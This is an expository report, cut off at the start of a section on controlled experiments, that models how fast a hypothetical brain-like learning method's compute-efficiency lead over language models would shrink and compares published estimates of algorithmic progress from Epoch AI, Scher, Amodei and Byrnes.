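# Algorithmic progress in language models as a moving target for brain-like learning methods

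## The question and the arithmetic of a shrinking lead

Algorithmic progress is the part of progress in artificial intelligence that comes from better methods rather than more or faster chips. In large language models, the text-predicting systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, it means that developers need less computation each year to match an existing model's performance. Anson Ho (2026), in *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress*, an essay for the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that the computation needed falls severalfold each year but warns that the error bars are very wide.

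Training a language model to a given level of performance takes less and less computation, which makes language models harder to replace. Some researchers expect a learning algorithm modelled on the brain to need orders of magnitude less computation than language models. Sceptics can reply that such a method would take years to mature, and that by then language models will need so much less computation to train that little or none of the advantage will be left.

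### What it means for a learning algorithm to become more efficient

A language model is a neural network that uses a large set of adjustable numbers to predict what comes next in a text. Nearly all current models use the Transformer, a network design from 2017. Developers train them by gradient descent, which means repeatedly running text through the network, measuring the error in its predictions, and shifting every adjustable number slightly in the direction that would have reduced that error. This report calls language models of this kind the incumbent, and it calls a different learning method that tries to match or replace them a challenger.

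Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Steven Byrnes (2025) cites in *Foom & Doom 1*. Performance improves with training compute along a fairly regular curve. A method with higher algorithmic efficiency needs less training compute to reach a given level of performance, so its curve lies further to the left.

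An improvement's compute multiplier is the factor by which it cuts the training compute needed for the same performance. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes a 2025 example from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. With a multiplier of 2, a developer gets a score of 40% on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million, or 60% for $50 million instead of $100 million. Developers can either save the money or spend it on training a better model.

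An efficiency multiplier depends on how performance is measured. Byrnes points out that better training data probably improves results on benchmarks and in applications without similarly improving perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text. The choice of measure matters even more for a method that does not learn by predicting text. Such a method might do very badly on perplexity but learn unfamiliar tasks very well, so the claim that it is "a thousand times more efficient" could hold on one measure but not the other.

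A count of operations also leaves out hardware utilisation, the fraction of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that a training run achieves. The rest of the time the chip is idle, usually because it is waiting for data. Byrnes imagines a company that runs at 60%, buys more chips, drops to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate, and then engineers its way back to 60%. The engineering is real work, but it only restores the original utilisation. A challenger that needed a tenth of the incumbent's operations but ran them at a tenth of the incumbent's utilisation would tie up the same chips for just as long.

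*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) distinguishes two rates of improvement that are both called algorithmic progress. Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. Researchers can measure it from release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute. Frontier progress is the yearly efficiency gain at the largest training scale, where new capabilities first appear. It is much harder to measure because it depends on how the methods of a few years ago would have performed with today's training compute.

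Catch-up and frontier progress can run at very different rates, partly because of distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early case that Ho describes, kept 97% of its parent model's capabilities with about 3% of the parent's training compute. That is a more than thirtyfold reduction, not counting the compute used to train the parent. Distillation doesn't help a developer at the frontier, who has no stronger model to copy. A challenger therefore competes with catch-up progress if it aims at abilities that language models have had for years, and with frontier progress if it aims at the best models of its day.

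### What "brain-like" means

The term "brain-like" describes how a system learns and does not specify the hardware. Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has written the most detailed account of the idea. In the abstract of his *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, he describes an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that would use "similar principles of learning and cognition as the human brain". He expects it to run on ordinary graphics chips.

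Byrnes's account centres on the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. In his chapter on "learning from scratch", he proposes that more than 90% of the human brain, including the cortex, starts life without useful content and acquires it from experience, while the rest, including the brainstem, does not. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* makes the same division, calling the two parts a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. Its author had earlier proposed that evolution built many specific cost functions into the brain, which train different parts of the cortex to learn what an animal needs. Byrnes describes the cortex as some 100 million repeating units, each with about six layers, all running more or less the same algorithm. Nobody knows what that algorithm is, though researchers have proposed dozens of theories, some with toy simulations.

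Byrnes distinguishes brain-like learning from language models by their reliance on imitation. A language model learns to produce the phrases that follow a given context in its training text. A person who hears a remark she does not understand is more likely to say "huh?" than to repeat it. Children who grow up without exposure to a grammatical language make one up, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language, and Byrnes believes a language model could not do so from training data that contain no grammatical text. He prefers to compare brain-like learning to AlphaZero, the game-playing program that learned from scratch without human games to copy.

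A brain-like learning algorithm is meant to learn as the brain does, especially the cortex, and not by imitating large amounts of human text. In practice, the boundary is less clear. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to *Foom & Doom 1* at length, objects that people learn by imitation too, and that developers would probably mix a brain-like method with far more imitation than any human brain gets. Another commenter, who has modelled the basal ganglia, suspects that the cortex does roughly the same type of thing as a Transformer. If so, a brain-like method would be more similar to current language models than Byrnes thinks. Its lead would probably be smaller, and it could use more of what language-model developers already know.

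### Why the date of the comparison matters

Suppose a laboratory shows in 2026 that its new method needs a thousandth of the compute of the best language models, but takes until 2031 to turn the method into something people can use. Potential users will then compare it with whatever they can train or buy in 2031, not with the language models of 2026.

Chip designers faced the same difficulty decades ago. A specialised processor does a narrow range of calculations much faster than a general-purpose one, but the advantage is a one-time gain. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) explains that few companies built specialised chips while general-purpose chips were improving quickly, because the next general-purpose chips would soon outperform them, wasting the millions spent on design. From 2000 to 2004, the performance per dollar of general-purpose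 chips rose by 48% a year. When the paper appeared, it had risen by less than 10% a year since 2008, and specialised chips had come back.

A twofold advantage lasts about 1.8 years against a rival that improves by 48% a year and about 7.3 years against one that improves by 10%. The speed-up that a special chip needed to be worth its cost fell accordingly. The Next Platform's *The Era of General Purpose Computers Is Ending* (2019) quotes Thompson and Spanuth's finding that, for an application with a market of about 83,000 processors, the required speed-up fell from a hundredfold in 2000–2004 to twofold in 2008–2013.

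Claims about brain-like learning do not always carry a clear date. Byrnes expects his future method to need 1,000 times less training compute than developers were using for language models in 2022. Read as a plain efficiency ratio, that lead is already four years old. If language models have improved threefold a year since then, about 12 of the 1,000 are left in 2026; if they have improved by 30% a year, about 350 are left. (Byrnes himself would reject this reading, because he doubts that language models can do the job at any price.)

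### Building the formula

The arithmetic needs five quantities besides time. The first is the initial lead, L, which is how many times more training compute today's incumbent needs than the fully developed challenger would need to reach the same performance. If the incumbent's compute efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after T years it will need 1/g^T of the compute it needs today, and the challenger's lead will have shrunk to L / g^T.

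That is too favourable to the challenger, because a new method does not reach its full potential right away. Engineers have to write fast code for the chips, find good settings and work out recipes that keep long training runs stable, and until they do, the method wastes compute. This loss of efficiency is the tooling deficit. The formula represents it with u, the share of its potential that the challenger has reached after T years. A value of 1/5 means that the challenger still uses five times as much compute as it would with mature tools. (If u also includes poor hardware utilisation, the result is strictly a ratio of chip time, not operations.) Byrnes guesses that optimisation might make a sufficiently slapdash early implementation of a training method 20 times faster, and that a threefold speedup might still be possible even after many months of work. Those guesses correspond to a u of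 1/20 and of 1/3.

The challenger's researchers will also have new ideas, and h stands for the yearly improvement that these bring.

Some of the advances that make language models more efficient will also help the challenger. Better code for moving data between chips may help both, but a better way to filter web text may not help a method that hardly relies on web text. Spillover, s, is the share of the incumbent's gains that a challenger can also use, as an exponent on g, so the challenger improves by a factor of g^s each year from spillover alone. If g is 3 and half the gains carry over, that factor is √3, or about 1.7, and the challenger's lead shrinks by a factor of 1.7 a year instead of 3.

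Together these give the surviving lead, which is the challenger's efficiency advantage over the incumbent of the same date, once the challenger has matured:

**R(T) = L × u × h^T / g^((1−s)T)**

The challenger needs less compute than the incumbent to reach the same performance when R is above 1, and more when R is below 1. Each improvement should be counted only once. Debugging and tuning belong in u, new ideas about the challenger's own algorithm belong in h, and anything its developers adopt from language models belongs in s.

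If u stays fixed, R falls to 1 at time T = ln(L × u) / ((1−s) ln g − ln h). If the denominator is zero or negative, the lead never runs out. For example, when g is 3 and s is 0.5, a challenger that improves by more than about 73% a year through its own ideas pulls further ahead. Few new fields have enough staff to improve that fast while the incumbent employs most of the engineers, but a young method may have easier discoveries left to make.

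### Some illustrative numbers

The inputs below are illustrative. Nobody has measured L for a brain-like method that could rival a language model, because no such method exists. The value of 1,000 is based only on the size of Byrnes's guess.

Published estimates of g range from about 1.3 to 60. Byrnes arrives at about 1.3 for changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the Transformer itself and better data. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) found that the compute needed halves about every eight months, which makes g roughly 3. A later paper by Ho and colleagues gives 6 as its main estimate. The highest value, 60, is the larger of Scher's two headline results; the other is 16. The four estimates in the table don't all measure the same thing, so the table shows what each would imply without taking a position on which is right.

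| Incumbent's yearly gain (g) | Years until a 1,000-fold lead is gone (u = 1, h = 1, s = 0) | Surviving lead after 5 years (u = 1/5, h = 1, s = 0) | The same with half the gains shared (s = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 26 | 54 | 104 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 0.8 | 13 |
| 6 | 3.9 | 0.03 | 2.3 |
| 60 | 1.7 | below 0.000001 | 0.007 |

In the row for g = 3, the challenger starts with a 1,000-fold lead in efficiency. After five years its tools are good enough to realise a fifth of that, or 200. The incumbent has meanwhile improved by a factor of 3^5, or 243. Dividing 200 by 243 gives 0.8, so the challenger ends up slightly less efficient than the language models of that time. At g = 1.3, the incumbent improves by a factor of only 3.7, and the challenger keeps a 54-fold lead.

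The bottom row mostly shows how badly short-run rates extrapolate. Sixtyfold a year for five years would compound to a nearly 800-million-fold improvement, and Scher does not forecast anything close to that. His overall expectation for a single year was about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Ho's best guess is around 10-fold, with a range from 2 to 50. Over five years, Ho's range compounds to anything from 32-fold to about 300-million-fold, so it hardly matters whether u is 1/5 or 1/10.

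Because the incumbent's gains compound, multiplying the initial lead L by ten adds only a fixed number of years to the life of the lead, about 2.1 if g is 3 and 8.8 if g is 1.3. With u at 1/5 and g at 3, the challenger needs an initial lead of about 1,200 to be level after five years, and almost 300,000 to be level after ten.

Tuning the challenger helps only if it adds to the lead faster than the incumbent's progress reduces it. Suppose engineers raise u from 1/20 to 1/3, again using Byrnes's two guesses, for a gain of 6.7 times. With g at 3 and no spillover, they have to finish within about 21 months, or the incumbent will have gained more than they did over the same period. With g at 1.3, they have a little over seven years.

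### Unequal budgets

A challenger with more efficient methods can still perform worse than the incumbent if it has less compute. Ho uses the term effective compute for a developer's training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. A challenger with 1% of the incumbent's compute needs an R of 100 to match the incumbent's effective compute. With the surviving lead of 54 from the table, it has only about half as much. With g at 1.3 and half the gains shared, R is 104, and the challenger has slightly more effective compute than the incumbent.

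The budget ratio also changes. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) cites an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. If that growth continued for five years, a challenger that started with an equal budget and never increased it would need an R of nearly 1,200 at the end. The fixed budget is a harsh assumption, since a method that began to work would attract money. Greenblatt expects a new paradigm to show its first useful results at very large scale, and he notes that the data centres built for language models would be available for it. Byrnes expects something closer to ten good chips in the hands of a small group, which he considers enough only because he thinks the target itself takes little compute to reach.

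### When the lead grows with scale

So far L has been a constant, the same for small and huge training runs. On a graph of performance against compute (with compute on a logarithmic scale), a constant lead means that the two curves run parallel. A scale-dependent improvement instead has a compute multiplier that grows with training compute, so the curves spread apart. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of an algorithm worth a factor of 2 at 10^15 FLOP and a factor of 1,000 at 10^25. The Transformer is a real precedent, since its lead over the older LSTM networks widened as experimenters gave both more compute.

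Suppose a challenger leads by a factor of 10 when the incumbent trains with 10^20 FLOP, and the lead grows tenfold for every thousandfold increase in compute. The lead is then 100 at 10^23 FLOP and 1,000 at 10^26 FLOP. Putting the L = 10 measured at 10^20 FLOP into the formula would understate the lead at 10^26 FLOP by a factor of 100.

Smaller tests would be even more misleading. By the same rule, the lead is only about 2 at 10^18 FLOP, a scale within reach of an academic experiment. With immature tools and a u of 1/5, the challenger would lose the comparison, and its inventors might well give up on a method that would have a thousandfold lead at the frontier.

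*The Quantum Tortoise and the Classical Hare* (2023) makes a similar comparison between quantum and ordinary computers. Quantum computers are slower but can run algorithms that ordinary ones cannot, so they finish first only on problems above a certain size. In the paper's example, the ordinary computer is a million times faster and the quantum algorithm is better by a factor of n, the size of the problem, so the quantum computer wins once n exceeds a million. A tooling deficit holds back a new learning method in the same way that slow hardware holds back a quantum computer. With u at 1/100, the challenger whose lead before the deficit is 10 at 10^20 FLOP breaks even at 10^23 and is ahead by a factor of 10 at 10^26. Forethought gives the Transformer as an example. If nobody had discovered it until 2026, even an awful implementation would beat the LSTM at today's scale, perhaps by a factor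 of 100, compared with 1,000 for a good implementation.

Such a lead lasts longer if training runs keep growing. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the challenger in the example gains a factor of 1.6 a year from scale alone. Against an incumbent with g = 3, that extends the life of a 1,000-fold lead from 6.3 years to about 11. With g = 1.3, the lead grows every year. These gains require the challenger to train at the larger scale too. With a small budget, it has less compute and is also at the scale where its advantage is smallest.

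A method's advantage can also shrink as compute grows. Forethought cites work on data filtering in which the benefit falls with compute until the best policy is not to filter at all. A brain-like method that does well in small demonstrations could follow the same pattern. If the slope in the example were reversed, a tenfold lead at 10^20 FLOP would become a tenfold disadvantage at 10^26.

Scale dependence also complicates g. Gundlach and colleagues offer extrapolated evidence that two scale-dependent changes could account for most of the incumbent's efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023. If so, much of the apparent yearly progress depended on growth in compute, whereas the formula's g^T term treats the gains as a function of time alone. If training runs stopped growing, g would probably fall, and a challenger would have longer to mature than the historical record suggests.

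### When the incumbent has a ceiling

The formula also fails if the incumbent's curve flattens out below the level of performance that matters. L is a ratio of two amounts of compute, and it has no numerator if no amount of compute takes the incumbent to that level. If the incumbent becomes three times more efficient every year, it will need a third as much compute each year to approach its ceiling, but it still won't pass it. Rates of catch-up progress don't apply here either, since they describe how fast compute requirements fall for capabilities that some model has already reached.

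Byrnes makes this kind of argument. He holds that language models gain their abilities quickly by imitating human text but then stay near the limit of existing human knowledge, so the shrinking of a thousandfold lead does not trouble him. On this view, the arithmetic in the table applies only to tasks that language models can already do.

A ceiling is difficult to establish from outside, because a flat stretch of the curve may only mean that the next improvement has not come yet. A ceiling also applies to a training method rather than to a company or product. Language-model developers have added reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems with checkable answers and learns from its successes. Forethought thinks this was probably responsible for the largest single leap in performance of the last few years, and Byrnes counts it among the changes that cannot really be expressed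 as efficiency. A system that adds other training to imitation therefore need not share imitation's limit. Greenblatt expects that developers would combine an early brain-like method with language models, which could also take those models past their ceiling.

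## Estimates from records of past models and prices

Most estimates of g, the factor by which language models become more efficient each year, come from records of models that developers have released. Researchers can use these records without paying to train a new model. But a newer model usually differs from an older one in design, training data, size and purpose all at once, so researchers have to separate the effects of these differences afterwards.

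Many studies give a halving time instead of a yearly factor. Leaving tooling and spillover aside, a thousandfold lead lasts about ten halving times, because ten halvings make a factor of 1,024.

### From image recognition to language

In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI re-implemented popular open-source image-recognition networks to measure how much less compute was needed to match AlexNet, the best such network of 2012. The requirement had fallen 44-fold, according to the summary in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. Dario Amodei, whose team did the work, gives the rate as 1.68-fold a year, which is a halving every 16 months. Hernandez and Brown also found that a 2017 Transformer matched a 2014 design on English-to-French translation with 61 times less compute, a halving roughly every six months. The same method therefore gave a rate of 1.7-fold a year for image recognition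 and 3.9-fold a year for translation.

Two years later, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu also studied image recognition, but they fitted a statistical model to published results. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every nine months instead of every 16. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* attributes roughly 45% of the progress in image recognition to more compute, 45% to better algorithms and 10% to more data.

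Anson Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and others then applied the statistical approach to language models. They gathered results for over 400 models from about 200 papers and their own tests, and 231 of these had all the information they needed. The models date from 2012 to 2023. They measured performance by how well each model predicted text from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. The estimate therefore covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, not the further training that turns it into an assistant.

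The team started from a scaling law, an equation that relates a language model's prediction error, or loss, to its size and its training data:

**loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β**

N is the number of adjustable numbers (parameters) in the model and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that no model can avoid. The second term is the error from the model being too small, and the third is the error from too little text. The exponents α and β set how quickly these two errors shrink as N and D grow.

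This equation doesn't include time, so to measure progress the team replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially, N × e^(at) and D × e^(bt). Here t is the number of years since a reference date. A later model then performs as if it were larger and had been trained on more text. Fitting the equation to the 231 models gives values for a and b.

Training compute is approximately 6 × N × D, where N is model size and D is the amount of training text, so the growth rates of efficiency in model size and in text add up to the growth rate of compute efficiency. If better methods halved the necessary model size every 24 months and the necessary text every 12, the necessary compute would halve every eight months. The team found about the same rate for language models, which is nearly a threefold gain in compute efficiency each year.

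### Why the published interval widened

The preprint and the NeurIPS version both give a halving time of about eight months, but their uncertainty ranges differ. The preprint's abstract gives a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. The conference abstract gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, which is wider even though a lower confidence level should make an interval narrower.

The two abstracts appear to report different calculations. The team tried about 90 variants of its equation and tested each by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its result from the rest. The preprint's interval of 5 to 14 months matches its result for the preferred variant alone, which has a central value of 8.4 months. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* as published at NeurIPS, the interval of 2 to 22 months matches the result of pooling many variants, 1.7 to 22.5 months. (The body of the paper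 calls this a 95% interval, while the abstract says 90%.) In the published version, the preferred variant alone gives 6.1 months, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3.

Ho writes in his essay for Epoch AI that the team also updated its data before calculating the wider interval. He adds that another researcher, Parker Whitfill, found a bug in the code, but that fixing it barely changed the numbers.

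The wider interval is the better guide for anyone planning a competing method, since it includes uncertainty about which equation is right. The preferred variant predicted held-out models well, but several other variants did almost equally well and implied different rates. The range of 2 to 22 months corresponds to yearly gains of 64-fold to 1.5-fold. A thousandfold lead would last 20 months at the fastest rate and about 18 years at the slowest.

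### How rising compute blurs the estimate

Training budgets doubled about every six months over the period the team studied, so newer models tended to have both better methods and more compute. The team had to decide how much of each improvement to credit to methods and how much to compute.

The same records of loss and compute can lead to very different estimates of algorithmic progress, depending on how much a doubling of compute is assumed to lower the loss. In a hypothetical example, loss falls by 0.10 each year while compute quadruples, which is two doublings. If each doubling lowers the loss by 0.03, compute accounts for 0.06 of the fall. Better methods account for the other 0.04, which is worth 1.3 doublings, or a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency. If each doubling lowers the loss by only 0.02, better methods are worth three doublings, or an eightfold gain. If each doubling lowers it by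 0.04, they are worth half a doubling, or a 1.4-fold gain.

The researchers can determine the value of doubling compute only by comparing models of similar age and different size. These comparisons can also mislead, because laboratories differ in skill. If the most skilled laboratories also have the largest budgets, the comparisons will overstate the value of compute and understate algorithmic progress. They will overstate progress if laboratories with small budgets compensate with cleverer methods. Ho concedes in his Epoch AI essay that his 2024 model ignored such differences. He cites an argument by Whitfill that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower.

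A smaller sample can leave even the direction of the effect uncertain. For the 127 non-Transformer models alone, the preprint's 95% interval for the halving time ran from minus 31 to plus 35 months, which is too wide to tell whether efficiency had improved.

Growing compute also hides the effect of scale-dependent improvements, to which Gundlach and colleagues attribute much of the measured trend.

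### Estimates from test scores

Perplexity leaves out much of what developers have worked on since 2023, including reasoning and tool use. Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, capture more of this, but each is useful for only a short time because early models score close to zero and, within a year or two, the best models get nearly everything right.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) joins many short-lived benchmarks into one long scale. It uses 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks to assign each model a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about 50%, and the expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as capability increases. Because many models have scores on several benchmarks, the scale can include both GPT-2 and GPT-5, although no single benchmark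 would suit both.

They then related capability to training compute with a simple equation:

**capability = k × log(compute) + b**

The slope k measures how much performance improves with extra compute, and b represents the quality of the methods and data. To find k, the researchers used families of models that Meta had trained at several sizes with the same recipe. This avoids part of the problem with rising compute, because models in a family differ in size but not in method. The average slope was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives a gain of about sixfold a year.

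That result depends on only three families with four models each. The LLaMA 2 family has a slope of 0.20, which implies a fourfold yearly gain, and the LLaMA 3.1 family has a slope of 0.12, which implies a 20-fold gain. Ho and colleagues were more suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to discard it. When each family's statistical error is included, the estimates range from no gain to 50-fold a year.

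The sixfold figure is based on the most capable models, whose developers sometimes made up for mediocre methods with a lot of compute. When the researchers tracked the models with the highest b instead, the rate was about ninefold, with a range of 3 to 40. A challenger would have to beat these models on efficiency, so the ninefold figure may be more relevant here. Both figures exclude models that the researchers knew to be distilled, but including them changed the main result only slightly, to about fivefold. This may be because developers often don't disclose distillation, so the sample probably already included some distilled models.

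### The 16- and 60-fold estimates

For *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with an Artificial Analysis index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of several score thresholds, he listed the models that had reached the threshold with less compute than any earlier model. He then drew a line through those models, and its slope gave the yearly fall in the compute required. This method does not use an equation for the value of compute.

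The data run from March 2023 to September 2025. Scher weighted the thresholds by how much he trusted each line and got an average of 57-fold a year, which he rounds to 60. The median threshold gave 16-fold a year. These rates correspond to halving times of 2 and 2.9 months.

The lines vary enormously, from a twofold fall per year at a score of 50 to about a 30,000-fold fall at 45. The line at 50 is based on two models released about five weeks apart. The line at 45 starts with Grok 3, on which xAI had spent a very large amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed the same threshold with far less. Scher points out that nobody had invented a tenfold improvement in that week. Without the line at 45, the weighted average falls from 57 to about 25, while the median hardly changes. That makes 16 to 25 a safer reading of his data than 60.

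Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and a co-author of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, objected that the result depended mainly on Grok 3 and one of Meta's models. Scher removed both and still got 44-fold for the average and 16-fold for the median, and Shah withdrew that claim. His other objections stand. Developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data over time. Newer models also reason at length before they answer, so part of the apparent reduction in training computation is computation moved to the time of use. Shah still agreed that threefold a year is too low for catch-up progress.

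Scher and Shah ended up with similar predictions. In late September 2025, a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 65.9 with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher predicted that a year later someone would reach 65 with about a twentieth of that compute. Shah's prediction worked out to about a thirteenth, though he thinks the measure overstates real progress.

### Checks over longer periods

Rates as high as 16- or 60-fold a year come from two and a half years of data, and comparisons over longer periods give lower rates. For Epoch AI, Ho compared GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model from 2025 that used about as much training compute but did much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. From the usual relation between compute and MMLU scores, he estimated a gain in efficiency of 2- to 5-fold a year. Ho also notes that a tenfold yearly gain would make DeepSeek-V3 a million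 times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. He finds this hard to reconcile with how similar their algorithms look, even though tenfold is his own best guess for the current rate.

The 2024 paper has a milder version of the same problem. Its halving time, applied from 2014 to 2023, implies that methods became 22,000 times more efficient, but its data show no gain of even 10,000-fold.

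A more recent comparison uses prices. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 for roughly $43,000. In 2026, the programmer Andrej Karpathy reported that his small model nanochat, trained for $73, matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Byrnes calculates that this 600-fold drop means the price halved every nine months. He estimates that cheaper hardware accounts for 6-fold, which leaves 100-fold, or 1.9-fold a year over seven years. He guesses that this remainder combines 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from faster code and 8-fold from better data.

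The gap between the long and short comparisons may be because progress has sped up, or because GPT-2 was tiny by current standards, so a model that only matches it gains little from improvements that work best at large scale. Scher's method also tends to overestimate progress. It always picks the model with the lowest compute at a given score, so it is more likely to select models whose compute has been underestimated than overestimated.

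### Amodei's fourfold rate

Amodei's January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* responded to the news that DeepSeek had come close to American models at lower cost. In a passage that Byrnes quotes at length, Amodei writes that frontier companies regularly find improvements, many of about 1.2-fold, some of about 2-fold and a rare one of about 10-fold. He cites the 2020 estimate of 1.68x/year, says that progress has probably sped up since, and guesses that the rate is now "maybe ~4x/year". As head of Anthropic, he can see results that outside researchers cannot, but he gives no calculation.

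Byrnes first took the figure as an average. Fourfold a year for seven years comes to 16,000-fold, and he couldn't name algorithmic changes that would account for anything close to that. He suspects that Amodei counts the work of adapting to new hardware as algorithmic progress. For example, Anthropic might buy chips that can calculate with less precise numbers and change its training code so that the lower precision does no harm, making training 1.3 times cheaper. Its engineers may record this as a 1.3-fold algorithmic improvement, while an outside analyst records it as better hardware. Multiplying algorithmic progress by hardware progress would then count the gain twice. Amodei's wording lends this some support, because he remarks that the 1.68 did not take efficiency and hardware into account just before he offers the higher number.

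Commenters replied that Amodei was describing the current rate and had not claimed that it held for seven years. This reading fits his words better and makes the implied total gain much less strange. If the annual rate rose steadily from 1.68-fold in 2020 to 4-fold in 2025, the gain over five years would be about 120-fold, compared with 1,000-fold at a constant 4-fold. Byrnes changed his wording but still holds that Amodei must believe in a gain of at least 3,000-fold over seven years, since three of the rare tenfold improvements would alone give 1,000-fold. He also doubts that progress is much faster now than in 2020, when there were easier discoveries left to make. One commenter answered that the field now has far more researchers, who may also be getting some help from AI.

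Some evidence suggests that algorithmic progress has sped up. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. But this includes the effect of larger training budgets, and their method detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. The 2024 study, which used data through 2023, found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up.

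For a challenger, the current rate of progress matters more than the historical average, if it lasts. The dispute over hardware also matters, because if part of the fourfold gain comes from better chips, the challenger's developers can buy the same chips and may keep up on that part, as long as their method runs well on them.

### What falling prices measure

*The Price of Progress* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, tracks the price users pay to reach a given benchmark score. Scher quotes its main finding, that the price fell 5- to 10-fold a year for frontier models on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Part of that fall reflects competition and cheaper hardware. The researchers removed the effect of competition by looking only at open models, which any company can host, and the effect of cheaper hardware by dividing by the fall in hardware prices. After both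 adjustments, the price still fell about threefold a year.

These estimates are based on the cost of the whole test. The price per token, the word fragment companies charge for, has fallen much faster, by about 82-fold a year in Scher's weighted average. But newer models use many more tokens to reason, so users' bills have not fallen nearly as quickly.

The threefold rate measures gains in inference efficiency, or how cheaply a finished model runs, and it can't be used as g in the formula for a challenger's lead. Developers can trade training efficiency for inference efficiency, or the reverse. If they train a small model on far more text than would make sense if training were the only expense, the model is expensive to train for its ability but cheap to run. Scher's comparison of two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen2.5-72B and a smaller Qwen3 model released seven and a half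 months later, shows the reverse. The newer model is better and took about an eleventh of the training compute. But it reasons at such length that Scher estimates it costs around $38 to run through the Artificial Analysis tests, about 11 times the older model's cost of roughly $3.40.

Byrnes believes that distillation explains most of the fall in inference costs. As the largest models improve, developers can distill each new one into a small model that is better than the last small model. A cheap model can then reach a level of performance that used to require a big, expensive one.

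A commenter objected that distillation should give a single jump. The first time a company distills its large model, the small version becomes much better than an ordinary small model. After that, the small version improves only as fast as the large one, so distillation adds nothing further. Byrnes answered with an example in which Alice distills an older Claude model into one with 100 billion parameters, and Bob distills a newer, stronger Claude model into one with 40 billion. The two small models score equally well because Bob's better starting model makes up for the heavier compression, and Bob's costs less to run. The commenter largely accepted this for a small model of fixed size.

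Distillation passes improvements from large models down to cheap ones, but some of those improvements came from spending more on training. Prices can therefore fall threefold a year without training methods becoming three times more efficient. Byrnes notes that the halving times from Epoch AI, Amodei and *The Price of Progress* are eight, six and seven and a half months. The agreement is probably a coincidence, since the first covers text prediction, the second possibly includes hardware and the third concerns the cost of use.

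### Which rate a challenger faces

The table shows how long a thousandfold lead would last across each estimate's range of uncertainty, with mature tools and no spillover.

| Estimate | What it follows | Central yearly gain | Range | Life of a 1,000-fold lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 | 1.7 to 18 years |
| Ho and colleagues | Benchmark scores of the most capable models | 6 | 1 to 50 | 1.8 years to unlimited |
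| Scher's forecast | Catch-up on benchmark scores | 20 | 2 to 200 | 1.3 to 10 years |
| Ho's guess for Epoch AI | All training, including post-training | 10 | 2 to 50 | 1.8 to 10 years |

The ranges overlap so much that the choice of target matters about as much as the choice of study. For example, GPT-4 scored 21.5 on the index that Scher used. Scher's trend line for the compute needed to score 20 starts with GPT-4 in March 2023 and falls 8.6-fold a year until July 2025, a total reduction of about 150-fold for roughly GPT-4's level. If a new method could have matched GPT-4 at its release with a thousandth of the compute, its advantage would have shrunk to about sevenfold by the summer of 2025, even if its tools had been perfect from the first day.

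Many of the models that set this pace were trained with help from larger models, whose compute is not included in the totals. Scher thinks leaving it out is right, because existing models will normally be available to help train new ones. A company choosing between a brain-like method and a small language model would probably agree, since it pays only for the small model. A researcher who wants to know which learning algorithm is better should include some of the larger model's compute, which makes the estimated progress of language models slower.

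A challenger that wants to lead has to keep up with progress at the frontier, which no study measures directly. The closest substitutes are the threefold rate for text prediction and the sixfold rate for the most capable models, both well below Scher's central results. The challenger also has to match the incumbent's growing budgets, so these slower rates do not make leading the easier goal.

If a brain-like method were the first to do a task language models could not, records of past models would not show how long its advantage would last. Language-model developers might learn a good deal just from knowing that the task was possible. If they could also buy access to the new system, they could train their own models on its output, which is how many small language models have caught up with larger ones.

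## Controlled experiments on where the gains came from

Controlled experiments can separate the effects of changes that appear together in the historical record. Researchers train the same small model repeatedly, alter one thing each time, and compare how much compute each version needs.

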